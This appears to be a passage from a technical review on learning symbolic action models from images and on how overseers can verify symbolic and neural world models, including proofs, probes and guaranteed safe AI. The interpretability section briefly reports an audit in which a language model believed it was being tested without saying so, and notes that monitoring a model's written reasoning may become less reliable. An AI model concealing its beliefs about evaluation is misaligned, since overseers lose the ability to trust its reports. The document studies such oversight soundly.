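### What misread images do to the guarantees

Both proofs assume that the learner sees every fact and every action correctly, that an action always has the same result in the same state, and that its preconditions are a simple list. The basic version of SAM also assumes that each slot of an action holds a different object. Image classifiers sometimes get facts wrong, which violates the assumption that the learner sees every fact correctly.

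One mistake is enough to make SAM unsafe. If the classifier reads clear(disc) as false before a successful move, SAM removes it from the preconditions and never restores it. More data makes this worse. If the classifier misses a true fact 2.19 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a real precondition has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving 100 recorded uses:

0.9781¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

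VSLAM can sometimes detect such errors. If a fact appears to become true in one use of an action but is false after another, no single list of effects fits, and the set of possible models becomes empty. The builder then knows that either the data or the assumptions are wrong, but not where the mistake is. A misreading that only removes a precondition may trigger no warning. Aineto and Scala leave learning from noisy data to future work.

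Juba and colleagues think SAM could tolerate random errors if every fact had the same error rate, or if each rate were known, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the environment is also partly random, they argue that learning a safe model seems impossible, because the learner couldn't tell a real precondition that the classifier sometimes misses from a fact that often happens to hold when the action is taken. Image classifiers often have different error rates for different facts, and their errors tend to repeat, so even the cases SAM might tolerate are a poor match for them.

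Recent methods tolerate noise but don't restore the guarantee. The *Passive Algorithms* page of AMLGym's software documentation lists SAM for complete observations, and ROSAME and NOLAM for complete but noisy ones. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, which it describes as robust to noisy observations. A robust method still learns well despite some errors, but this is weaker than a proof that every plan will work. SkillWrapper's proof doesn't cover noisy data, since it too assumes correct facts.

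A builder can still use SAM's reasoning as a check, by counting how often the classifier read each learned precondition as false just before a successful action and comparing this with the classifier's error rate on hand-labelled images. If the classifier reads clear(disc) as false before 2 per cent of moves and misses it about that often on the labelled images, clear(disc) may well be a real precondition. If, with the same error rate, it reads clear(disc) as false before 40 per cent of moves, clear(disc) almost certainly isn't one.

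### Data that would settle the doubtful roles

More random walks from ordinary starting states won't help, because some facts are true in all of those states. Kikaj and colleagues suggest collecting traces in which those facts are sometimes false. For Towers of Hanoi, this means starting with a large disc on a small one. If the arm can move the large disc away, smaller(from, disc) isn't necessary for the move.

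A builder can plan such trials from the learned model by listing the facts that were true before and after every successful use of an action. For each fact, the builder sets up a state in which it is false and the other likely preconditions are true, then has the robot try the action. The fact is unnecessary if the action succeeds and necessary if it fails, unless the failure had an unrelated cause, such as a slipping gripper. Repeating the trial helps rule out such causes, and a person can check the facts by eye so that the result doesn't depend on the classifier. No trial can separate facts that always change together.

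Programs can also choose which trials to run. Aineto and Scala suggest concentrating on the region between their two limits, where the possible models disagree. OHCAM uses its current uncertainty to guide exploration. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) describes NOAM, which favours actions predicted to be informative while also working towards goals. Its learned models were good enough to solve most problems in several standard domains with numeric quantities. These methods suit a simulator, or a robot that can fail without damage. Where failure could cause damage, SAM's cautious default is the better choice, and a person should decide whether each doubtful precondition makes sense.

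Trials also can't reveal a rule that exists only because people want it. A real robot arm can put a large disc on a small one. The attempt would succeed, so the learner would drop smaller(to, disc), the central rule of the game. Unless the simulator enforces such a rule, a person has to write it into the model.

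## Checking a symbolic model for safety, compared with checking a neural one

Once a builder has settled the doubtful roles, the model is a short text that an overseer can check without the images or the robot. What the overseer proves about the model is true of the real table only if the model and the interpretation of the camera images are correct.

### Reading the schemas and searching for a forbidden state

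Blocksworld has four schemas with 18 real roles between them, so reading the whole model takes a few minutes. A reader can spot a false line, such as the one in pix2pred's Cleanup model that makes a table clear as soon as the robot removes one object. A missing line is harder to notice. Suppose a learner has made arm-empty a prevail condition of unstack(x, y), when it should be a precondition that the action deletes. The schema then lacks the line (not (arm-empty)), but all its other lines are correct.

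A planner can find out what such a gap allows. The overseer enters a forbidden state as the goal and runs the search. Take the earlier state, with A on B, D on C, and B, C and E on the table, and the goal of holding A and E at the same time. With the faulty schema, the planner returns a plan of two actions:

unstack(A, B), pickup(E)

The second action is possible because arm-empty is still true after the first. With the correct schema, an exhaustive search of all 866 states finds no plan, which shows that none exists for these two blocks in this five-block world. A search that runs out of time before finding a plan doesn't show that none exists.

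Replaying plans that are known to work would miss this mistake. The faulty schema only leaves an extra fact true, and no Blocksworld action requires a fact to be false, so every plan that works with the correct model also works with the faulty one.

The overseer can also search for a state that should be reachable. NeSyAM often learns extra preconditions. For example, it might learn that stack(x, y) requires on-table(y). If all five blocks start on the table, the planner then finds no way to build a tower of three.

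### Proving a rule for any number of blocks

A search covers one set of objects at a time, but a proof can cover all of them. Count a true fact as 1 and a false one as 0, and define

K = arm-empty + the number of blocks held

The rule to prove is that K is always 1, meaning the arm is either empty or holding exactly one block. This is true in any sensible starting state, so the proof only has to show that if K is 1 before an action, it is still 1 afterwards.

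| Schema | True before, by the preconditions | False before, because K is 1 | Change in arm-empty | Change in blocks held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup(x) | arm-empty | holding(x) | −1 | +1 |
| putdown(x) | holding(x) | arm-empty | +1 | −1 |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x) | arm-empty | +1 | −1 |
| unstack(x, y) | arm-empty | holding(x) | −1 | +1 |

The "false before" column matters because adding a fact that is already true would change nothing. In every row the two changes cancel, so K stays at 1.

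The argument does not depend on the number of blocks. An action can change only facts about the blocks in its slots, so holding(z) stays the same for every other block z. The four rows therefore cover all 50 actions in a five-block world and all 20,000 in a hundred-block world.

If unstack lacks the delete effect on arm-empty, the change in arm-empty in the last row becomes 0. The number of blocks held still rises by one, so K goes from 1 to 2. The other three rows still balance, so the overseer knows to correct the unstack schema.

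Two more sums cover the rest of the scene. For every block x,

on-table(x) + holding(x) + the number of blocks directly under x = 1

clear(x) + holding(x) + the number of blocks directly on x = 1

All four schemas preserve these sums as well. Together, the three rules involve all five predicates, and removing any one of the model's 18 add and delete effects violates at least one rule. The rules can't detect an extra precondition, because it changes no sum, so the search for states that should be reachable is still necessary. The Blocksworld model that Xi and colleagues published in 2026 also satisfies all three rules, even though the names of its pickup and putdown schemas are swapped.

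The choice of rule can decide whether a proof succeeds. "The arm never holds two blocks" is true in Blocksworld, but a proof that checks it one action at a time fails. A state in which the arm holds A and arm-empty is also true satisfies the rule, but pickup(E) leads from it to a state that doesn't. The stronger rule, K = 1, excludes that starting state, which no real sequence of actions reaches. Some planners look for useful rules automatically. Fast Downward, for instance, searches a model for groups of facts of which at most one can be true. If it doesn't find an expected group in a learned model, the overseer has a reason to inspect the schemas involved.

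### Validating, repairing and explaining plans

Validating a plan means going through its actions in order and checking each action's preconditions before applying it. Suppose someone proposes pickup(B), stack(B, E) for putting B on E in the same starting state. The check fails at the first action because A is on B, so clear(B) is false. Validating a plan of 20 Blocksworld actions takes at most 160 lookups and updates. The procedure is the same whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan. VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, validates plans written in PDDL.

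An overseer can also add a condition that no recording would teach. If D is fragile and nothing should go on top of it, one new predicate and one new precondition are enough:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (sturdy ?y))
  :effect (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The problem file then lists every block except D as sturdy. Only stack can put a block on D, and it now requires sturdy(D), which no schema makes true, so no valid plan of any length puts anything on D. The repair needs no new data or training, but it restricts only a robot that follows plans made with this model. It can also make a goal impossible, such as having E on D, so the overseer should rerun the searches for states that ought to be reachable.

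The same text can explain why the planner chose one plan over another. For the goal of having B on E, a shortest plan is

unstack(A, B), putdown(A), pickup(B), stack(B, E)

An overseer might wonder why the arm didn't put A on D instead of on the table. That action fails a precondition because D isn't sturdy. Putting A on E is possible, so the overseer can force that choice and plan again. The best plan then takes six actions instead of four, because A has to come off E before B can go there. When two plans are equally good, the choice between them may be arbitrary, with no explanation in the model.

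### What exact checks cost

The number of states that an exhaustive search must cover grows very quickly. Five blocks have 866 possible states, ten have about 105 million, and twenty have about 6 × 10²⁰. Planners can often avoid visiting most of them, but not in every model. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists in propositional STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Plans can also be very long. Moving a tower of n discs in Towers of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so with 20 discs even the validator must check more than a million actions.

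The work needed for a proof like the one above depends on the number of schemas, not the number of objects, though somebody has to find a rule that works. Unnecessary slots in learned schemas make planning take more computation. With 20 objects, a schema with two slots gives 380 actions. A schema with seven slots, like one that Maiworm's program produced for Blocksworld, would give about 390 million if any object could fill any slot.

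A model small enough to check also leaves out details. No Blocksworld schema mentions the arm's path or the strength of its grip, so none of these checks can show whether the arm will knock over one tower on its way to another.

### Which checks survive without names

Latplan's model is also written in PDDL, so a program can run most of the same checks on it, but a person has trouble saying what to check.

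| Check | Lifted model with named predicates | Latplan's unnamed bits |
|---|---|---|
| Read the schemas | Yes | Shows which bits change, but not what they mean |
| Search for a forbidden state | Any combination of facts | One complete state at a time, given as an image |
| Prove a rule | For any number of objects | For one set of objects, and only about bits |
| Validate a plan | Yes | Yes |
| Add a condition | Yes | Only after decoding the relevant bits |
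| Explain a choice | In facts and plan lengths | In bits, images and plan lengths |

Asai and colleagues point out that symbolic planners guarantee that they will find a plan whenever one exists and that the plan will be a shortest one, while purely neural systems guarantee neither. Latplan keeps both guarantees within its own model because an ordinary planner does the search. The guarantees don't depend on what z36 means.

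The main difficulty is specifying the forbidden states. "The arm holds two blocks" describes a large set of states, and the overseer would need an image of each. Training images show only what happened, so the encoder has never processed a picture of an arm with two blocks and may give it arbitrary bits. If the planner then finds no route to those bits, the overseer learns very little about whether the arm could hold two blocks. In a tiny world, the overseer can get around this by looking at an image of every state. STRIPS-WM's model of three blocks, for example, has only 16.

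### Simulating a neural dynamics model

A neural dynamics model has no schemas to read, so the simplest check is to run it. The overseer supplies a starting image and a sequence of actions, and compares the predictions with what really happens. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a precise standard for this comparison:

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

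Here s is the real state, a is an action, f is the real change, f̂ is the learned one, and r turns a real state into the model's vector. Acting and then encoding should give the same vector as encoding and then predicting. A model is called faithful if this holds for every state and action and if different states always get different vectors.

They tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which train on rewards from a particular task, and LeWM (the LeWorldModel described earlier), which learns only to predict. The test worlds were a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simple reaching arm. For each world, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, gave the models the recorded actions and measured how far the predicted vectors drifted from the encoded ones.

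None of the models was faithful. With the cart and pole, all three models' predictions from images departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps, so a good score on a task is weak evidence that a model predicts well.

Simulation also covers only the action sequences somebody tries, while the proof about K covers every sequence of every length. If just five actions were possible at each step, a single starting state would allow almost ten million sequences of ten actions, and a neural model may respond differently to each small change in the image.

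### Probing for facts

An overseer can look for specific quantities in a model's vectors using probes, which are small networks trained to recover them. In the same study, probes recovered positions well in most conditions, with errors 0 to 7 per cent as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocities were harder to recover, with errors of 3 to 22 per cent on the same measure, and the results were worse for models that learned from images than for models that received the true state.

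A fact that a probe can recover may still play no part in the model's predictions. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested this on two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores. When Zhang shifted the internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with a fact, the predictions changed to match, which is evidence that the models use this information. However, a fact doesn't always have its own coordinate. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) cites work on video models in which the direction of motion is spread across many units.

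Even perfect probes can miss faulty dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a controller the exact state of the cart and pole but added errors to the predicted changes. The probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the controller performed worse. An overseer should therefore apply probes to predicted vectors as well as encoded ones. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) does this for a robot arm. In one task, the object positions decoded from predicted vectors were off by 21.9 millimetres, compared with 25.3 for those decoded from real observations. The predictions were about as accurate as the probe could measure, but a probe with that much error can't distinguish a gripper touching an object from one a centimetre away.

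An overseer could also use probes to test the rule about K, by training one for arm-empty and one for each holding fact, then adding up their outputs after every predicted step. A sum of 2 would mean that the model or a probe had made an error. Unlike the proof, this test needs labelled examples of every fact and checks only predictions the model has already made.

### Formal bounds on neural networks

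A verifier can prove that a neural network is safe for a whole range of inputs. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output, and if that range includes no unsafe state, the network is safe for all those inputs. The calculated range is usually wider than the true one, and the excess grows with each step predicted. If every step widened it by 10 per cent, it would be about 17 times too wide after 30 steps, and the verifier could no longer rule out much. The next-state rule in STRIPS is exact, so repeated prediction adds no such error.

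Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images. A verifier can't analyse a real camera, so they trained a small network to draw the image for any state of the system and any values of a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. Their program divides the possible starting states into cells and handles each one as follows:

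1. It simulates many samples from the cell. If any of them ends in an unsafe state, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Otherwise, it calculates bounds on the future states and splits the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose.
3. For whatever remains, it analyses several steps together, then works backwards from the unsafe states.

On a greyscale version of the task, the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the state space unresolved, while this procedure resolved the whole space. On a colour version, which nobody had verified before, it resolved more than 80 per cent. Resolved cells include those that turned out to be unsafe.

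This is progress, but on a much easier problem than verifying a full neural dynamics model. The learned network only generates images, and equations supply the motion. Akinwande and colleagues also built the network from operations that verifiers handle well, avoiding some common ones, such as layer normalization, whose bounds are loose. The number of starting cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

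They chose physical conditions as inputs because no one can tell whether a guarantee over a region of meaningless numbers covers driving at dusk. The same problem arises with Latplan's bits.

Other methods deal with the learned dynamics themselves. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) calculates a guaranteed limit on the difference between a neural model and the system it imitates. A verifier can then analyse the neural model and treat that difference as a bounded disturbance. This requires a description of the real system, which a learner working from video doesn't have. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) addresses systems without known equations. It reports finding no earlier method with guarantees for both the learned dynamics and the translation of a safety rule into the network's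 internal vectors. An overseer needs both, because a proof about the wrong region of vectors doesn't show that the safety rule holds.

### What reading neural networks can now do

The best-known work on reading neural networks concerns language models, and it has moved away from complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team had aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together, but over the past year has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their text may become less reliable. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*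 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One language model learns to describe a vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

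Such a description comes from a separate network whose training rewards rebuilding the vector rather than writing true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods. A person who reads a schema, by contrast, is reading the actual rule that the planner computes with.

Some researchers think neural networks are more readable than this suggests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that individual neurons in language models have functions that people can describe briefly and predict. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

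Shone and Dunlap also examined attempts to make language models forget hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A repair to a symbolic model is much easier to confirm, because after someone deletes a line from a schema, the planner has no other copy of it.

None of these language-model results shows how well the same tools would work on a network that predicts the movement of blocks.

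### Whether people understand symbolic models better

All the checks that depend on a person assume that people understand schemas. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) tested a similar assumption in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*. Their program treats a game-playing agent as a black box and records its play. It describes the changes with predicates that people supplied, then tests the agent in a simulator to find the preconditions and effects of each thing it can do. This produces a STRIPS-like model even if the agent works in a completely different way.

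In one experiment, 108 people recruited online were told the rules of a simple game in which a hero must defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. Half the participants read descriptions of six learned abilities, such as defeating the monster, with their conditions and results. The other half read what each key on the keyboard does. Everyone then answered five questions, each showing two pictures of the game and several ways of getting from the first to the second.

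After the researchers discarded unreliable responses, 43 people remained in the abilities group and 41 in the keyboard group. The abilities group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. They also usually picked the right short summary of an ability from eight options. Everyone got four of the six abilities right, but 16 per cent thought that "pick key" meant "break key", and 9 per cent confused going to the door with going to a wall.

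The comparison favours the abilities group because one ability can replace many key presses, and some keyboard answers were more than a dozen presses long. Much of the advantage may therefore come from describing the game in larger steps, which a system without preconditions and effects could also do. The participants read English sentences made from templates, not PDDL, and none of them worked with a neural dynamics model.

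The questions also tested whether people could use a correct description, but an overseer has to notice an incorrect one. A more relevant experiment would give one group the Blocksworld schemas without the delete effect on arm-empty, and another group a neural model with the same fault, plus simulations and probes. It would then count how many people in each group found the fault.

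## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

In the 2026 Blocksworld model from Xi and colleagues, the pickup schema puts a block down. Their Gripper model also has swapped names. Its pick schema releases a ball that the gripper is carrying, its drop schema grabs one, and move(a, b) takes the robot from room b to room a. Both models still count as correct because the scoring allows renaming.

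The labelled first and last states link the predicate names to facts, but without a record of the actions, nothing links a schema name to an event. The Gripper model has four equivalent versions, and the Logistics model has 16. Every name in the published Logistics model is right, but if all versions are equally likely, that happens in only one of every 16 runs on average.

ROSAME-I avoids the problem because it trains each schema only on events recorded under that schema's name. Without a full record, a few examples are enough to correct the names. Blocksworld needs three: one pickup or putdown, one stack and one unstack. Gripper needs one pick or drop and one move. Correcting the names after training is simplest, because if a builder gave the solver a known action during training, the step that matches the solver's schema names to ROSAME's could swap the names back. A careful reader can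 also correct most of the names without examples, since a schema that removes holding(x) and adds on-table(x) must describe putting a block down.

### Two meanings that fit the same data

Predicates can go wrong in a similar way, and the error is harder to notice. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still satisfies the training data and the logical rules. The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023).

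Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a small example with handwritten digits. A classifier reads two digits separately, a fixed rule adds them, and training checks only the sum. The data contain a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. Two sets of readings fit:

| Digit in the image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
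| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so its training error is zero, although it misreads every digit. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would rule it out. The first requires the image of a 5 to be read as 5, and the other sums then determine how 4, 3 and 2 are read.

In other tasks, no amount of such data helps. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A classifier that reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians still leads to the right decision in every scene. An overseer could even prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. But if someone reuses the classifier in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

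*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut, in which the classifier satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For instance, a classifier that never reports a hand over the table satisfies the rule "if a hand is over the table, the arm stays still".

Learning an action model leaves room for more shortcuts, because the program learns the rules as well as the meanings. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that labels can then make the classifier accurate without making the rules correct. Kikaj and colleagues count undecidable preconditions as shortcuts for this reason. NeSyAM bans adding facts that are already true, partly to reduce shortcuts.

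### What rules shortcuts out

A task has no shortcuts if only the correct assignment of meanings fits the data and the rules. For example, a small task might have two bits and a label that gives only whether they differ. A classifier that reads both bits at once can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. Each combination has two readings that give the correct label, so the label is always right in 2⁴ = 16 of these assignments. One of the 16 is the intended assignment and the other 15 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every combination.

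If the same classifier reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If, in addition, the label gives the sum of the bits instead of whether they differ, no shortcut remains.

This example changes the rules and the design of the classifier, two of the four factors identified in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). The other two are the training loss and the combinations in the training data. For example, a loss that requires the program to redraw the image from the symbols penalizes a classifier that gives two different digits the same reading, but not one that consistently swaps them.

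*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that symbols can have the wrong meanings even when no two meanings can be swapped without contradicting the data. For example, suppose there are three places around a circular table, and the data give only how many places clockwise one object is from another. Swapping two place names would reverse the direction and contradict the data, but moving every name one place clockwise would still fit the data.

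### How often shortcuts occur

The 2023 team trained three neurosymbolic methods until each had 30 runs that fitted the training data almost perfectly. In one task, the label was whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and every run learned a shortcut. In another, the label was the sum of two handwritten digits, and 82.9 to 100 per cent of runs learned a shortcut, depending on the method. The data for both tasks contained every combination of bits or digits. When the classifier had to process each bit or digit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

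Separate processing was not enough when the data left out some combinations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall. "Answers" are the sums, products or driving decisions, and "symbols" are the digits or facts they depend on.

| Task and training labels | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums of a few digit pairs | 99.5 | 0.0 |
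| Sums and products of the same pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving decisions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving decisions and the facts in each image | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The top row comes from training on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, which allowed the program to swap even digits with odd ones. The driving task uses frames from real traffic and 21 facts, such as whether the road is clear. For this task, Marconato and colleagues used a method that guarantees decisions consistent with the safety rules, but it identified the facts poorly. Some of its mistakes must be ordinary recognition errors, since a classifier trained on the facts alone scored only 60.3.

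### When the proof holds and the robot still goes wrong

The proof about K, the sum of arm-empty and the number of blocks held, shows that no sequence of actions in the model makes the arm hold two blocks. It does not cover the link between the model and the table, and that link can fail in three ways.

Swapping the names pickup and putdown doesn't invalidate the proof, but the proof may then cover different movements from the ones the robot makes. Suppose the arm is holding A, and the plan is to put A on the table and then lift E. With the names swapped, the plan reads pickup(A), putdown(E). A robot that runs its own commands under those names will try to lift the block it is already holding and then put down a block it doesn't have.

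**A misread image.** Suppose all the names are right and the arm is holding A, but the classifier reports that the arm is empty and A is on the table. K is 1 in the reported state, so the proof applies and the plan check accepts pickup(E). The arm then reaches for E while still holding A. Checking K in every reported state wouldn't catch this, because the two errors cancel in the sum. SkillWrapper's errors about the empty gripper and the held object nearly always came in pairs like this.

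**A missing proposition.** Finally, suppose the arm is holding a sixth block, F, which isn't on the list of objects. The model has no proposition holding(F), so the classifier has to represent the scene with the 36 propositions it has. If it classifies the arm as empty, K is 1 and the model allows the arm to pick up another block. If it classifies the arm as neither empty nor holding any listed block, K is 0, so the proof's starting assumption fails and a program can stop the robot. The outcome depends on how the classifier responds to a scene it never saw in training. Research on shortcuts offers little help because it generally assumes that the program's symbols match the facts that matter. The 2025 survey describes the case where they don't as unexplored.

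### Labelled states and labelled facts

In the 2026 tests by Xi and colleagues, labelled first and last states were enough to give every predicate its intended role in all six action models. This follows because the scoring allowed schemas and their slots to be renamed, but not predicates. All the published comparisons include both the first-state and last-state labels, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

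Labels help only with facts that vary in the labelled states. Suppose that every recording starts and ends with an empty arm, as a person's demonstrations easily might. The labels then never show holding as true, and this model fits them:

| Schema | Deleted preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| pickup(x) | clear(x), on-table(x) | none |
| putdown(x) | none | clear(x), on-table(x) |
| stack(x, y) | clear(y) | clear(x), on(x, y) |
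| unstack(x, y) | clear(x), on(x, y) | clear(y) |

The accompanying classifier always reports that the arm is empty. After pickup(A), block A has no location, and the model allows pickup(E) straight away. K is still always 1, because arm-empty is always true and no block ever counts as held. The mistake can be detected because pickup breaks the rule that every block must be on the table, in the arm or on another block. The random walks that Xi and colleagues used avoid the problem because they can end with a block in the arm. For the same reason, it would help to stop some recorded demonstrations halfway.

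The most direct remedy is for a person to label particular facts in some of the images, but the results are mixed. In the driving task, such labels raised the symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered the decision score by about three points. They didn't help with left turns, because many of the labels for the relevant facts were wrong. On the sums of even or odd digits, labels for some of the concepts left two of the three methods with symbol scores below 1. Adding a loss that encouraged the classifier to use a wider range of readings raised those two scores to 88.0 and 98.6.

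A flexible network can also misread unlabelled combinations of facts even after it learns the labelled ones, so in the worst case a person would have to label every combination. Having the classifier read each object separately reduces this risk, because what it learns about a block in one arrangement then carries over to others.

### Classifiers that report uncertainty

A neural classifier can be very confident about a symbol it has learned wrongly. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) addresses this by training several classifiers on the same task and pushing them toward different meanings that fit the data. The classifiers agree where the data settle a symbol's meaning and disagree elsewhere, which makes their averaged output uncertain. In a digit task, the averaged output was uncertain for every digit except zero, the only one without a reasoning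 shortcut.

In the driving task, it reduced the calibration error for the facts (the gap between confidence and accuracy) from 84 to 58 per cent, which is still far too large for a robot to rely on the reported confidence. The uncertainty is more useful for choosing what to label. When people labelled the facts the program was least sure about, accuracy rose faster than when they labelled facts chosen at random.

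ROSAME's classifier can't represent this kind of uncertainty on its own, because separate probabilities can't capture the possibility that two facts have either both kept their intended meanings or swapped them. A builder could instead train five to ten classifiers, which the 2025 survey reports was enough in practice. However, comparing them would reveal only ambiguity in the task. If they all fail to detect a sponge against a background of the same colour, they will all give the same wrong answer.

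### Checks by people

The most reliable test is for a person to label images not used in training and compare those labels with the classifier's output, one fact at a time. The person should choose images by fact instead of at random. The arm holds A in only 73 of the 866 states of five-block Blocksworld, so if all states are equally common, 100 random images will include about eight of them. If the person checks 100 independent images in which the arm holds A and finds no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier misses that fact less than 3 per cent of the time. They also need to check images in which the fact is false.

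The pattern of mistakes shows whether they are easy to fix. If the classifier reports holding(A) exactly when the arm holds D, and holding(D) exactly when it holds A, swapping the two names fixes the problem. If it gives the same output in both cases, swapping the names can't distinguish them.

### Comparing the prediction with the next image

A running robot can also check itself. After each action, the program applies the schema to the state the classifier read before the action and compares the result with the state it reads afterwards. Xi and colleagues use this comparison as a training loss, but they don't test it as a way to flag errors while the robot runs.

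An alarm of this kind should catch swapped action names at the first step, because the model predicts that putdown(E) will leave E in the arm and the next image shows an empty arm. It can also catch an occasional misreading. It can't catch a shortcut that is consistent across both images, such as the always-empty arm, because training has already removed the disagreement between the prediction and the reading of the next image. If the arm is holding the unlisted block F, the alarm may sound only after the arm has hit something. Because the alarm always comes after the action, it can prevent the next mistake but not the first.

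False alarms are another problem. With the 2026 classifier for grid Blocksworld, each reading is right 97.81 per cent of the time. Comparing all 36 facts after a pickup depends on 68 readings: 36 from the later image, and 32 from the earlier one for the facts that pickup leaves alone. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − 0.9781⁶⁸ ≈ 0.78

so the robot would stop after about three-quarters of its normal pickups. Checking only the four facts that pickup should change reduces this to about 8.5 per cent, but the robot would then miss a tower that it knocked over on the way.

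A builder could also try using NeSyAM's emission model to flag images that fit no state, which might catch an unlisted block. Kikaj and colleagues use the emission model only to train the action model.

### Keeping the opaque part in one place

None of these remedies makes the classifier readable. The ResNet-18 network that ROSAME-I uses for drawn scenes has about 11 million parameters, compared with 15 million in the whole of LeWorldModel. A symbolic world model can therefore have almost as many unreadable parameters as a neural one.

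The advantage is that the classifier outputs only labels that a person can check by looking at the image, such as whether A is on B. When a plan fails, an overseer can compare these labels with the images and find out whether the classifier or a schema was wrong. With a neural dynamics model, the overseer first has to train probes to get comparable labels, and an error could then come from the encoder, the predictor or the probe.

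The proof also shows which answers matter most. Whether K is 1 at the start depends on only six of the 36 facts: arm-empty and one holding fact for each block. If those six are as accurate as the average fact and errors are independent, the 2026 classifiers read all six correctly in about 88 per cent of grid images and 96 per cent of drawn ones. Neither figure is good enough for a safety system, but an overseer knows which readings to improve and can do so without changing the proof, for example by adding a pressure sensor to the gripper.

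Testing the answers still doesn't show how the classifier reaches them. In the grid images, a held block always appears in the middle cell of the top row, and no other block can be in that row. A classifier can therefore get every holding fact right from that one cell, without using anything about the arm. More test images of the same kind would not reveal this, but a camera in a different position could make every answer wrong. Tests of the 36 facts also don't cover a person's hand reaching across the table, because none of the facts is about a hand.

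## How far the argument reaches for advanced AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to use checks like those on Blocksworld for far more capable systems. In the strongest version of the argument, nobody has to understand the AI itself, provided that it can't act directly. A separate program checks each action the AI proposes against an explicit model of the world and a written rule about acceptable outcomes, and allows only the actions that pass.

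### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name and divided it into three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

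In the small case of Blocksworld, the schemas are the world model, "the arm never holds two blocks" is the specification, and the proof about K is the kind of result a verifier should produce. Without a world model, a verifier can check only the output itself, such as whether a motor command stays below a speed limit, and not what the output will lead to.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

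| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
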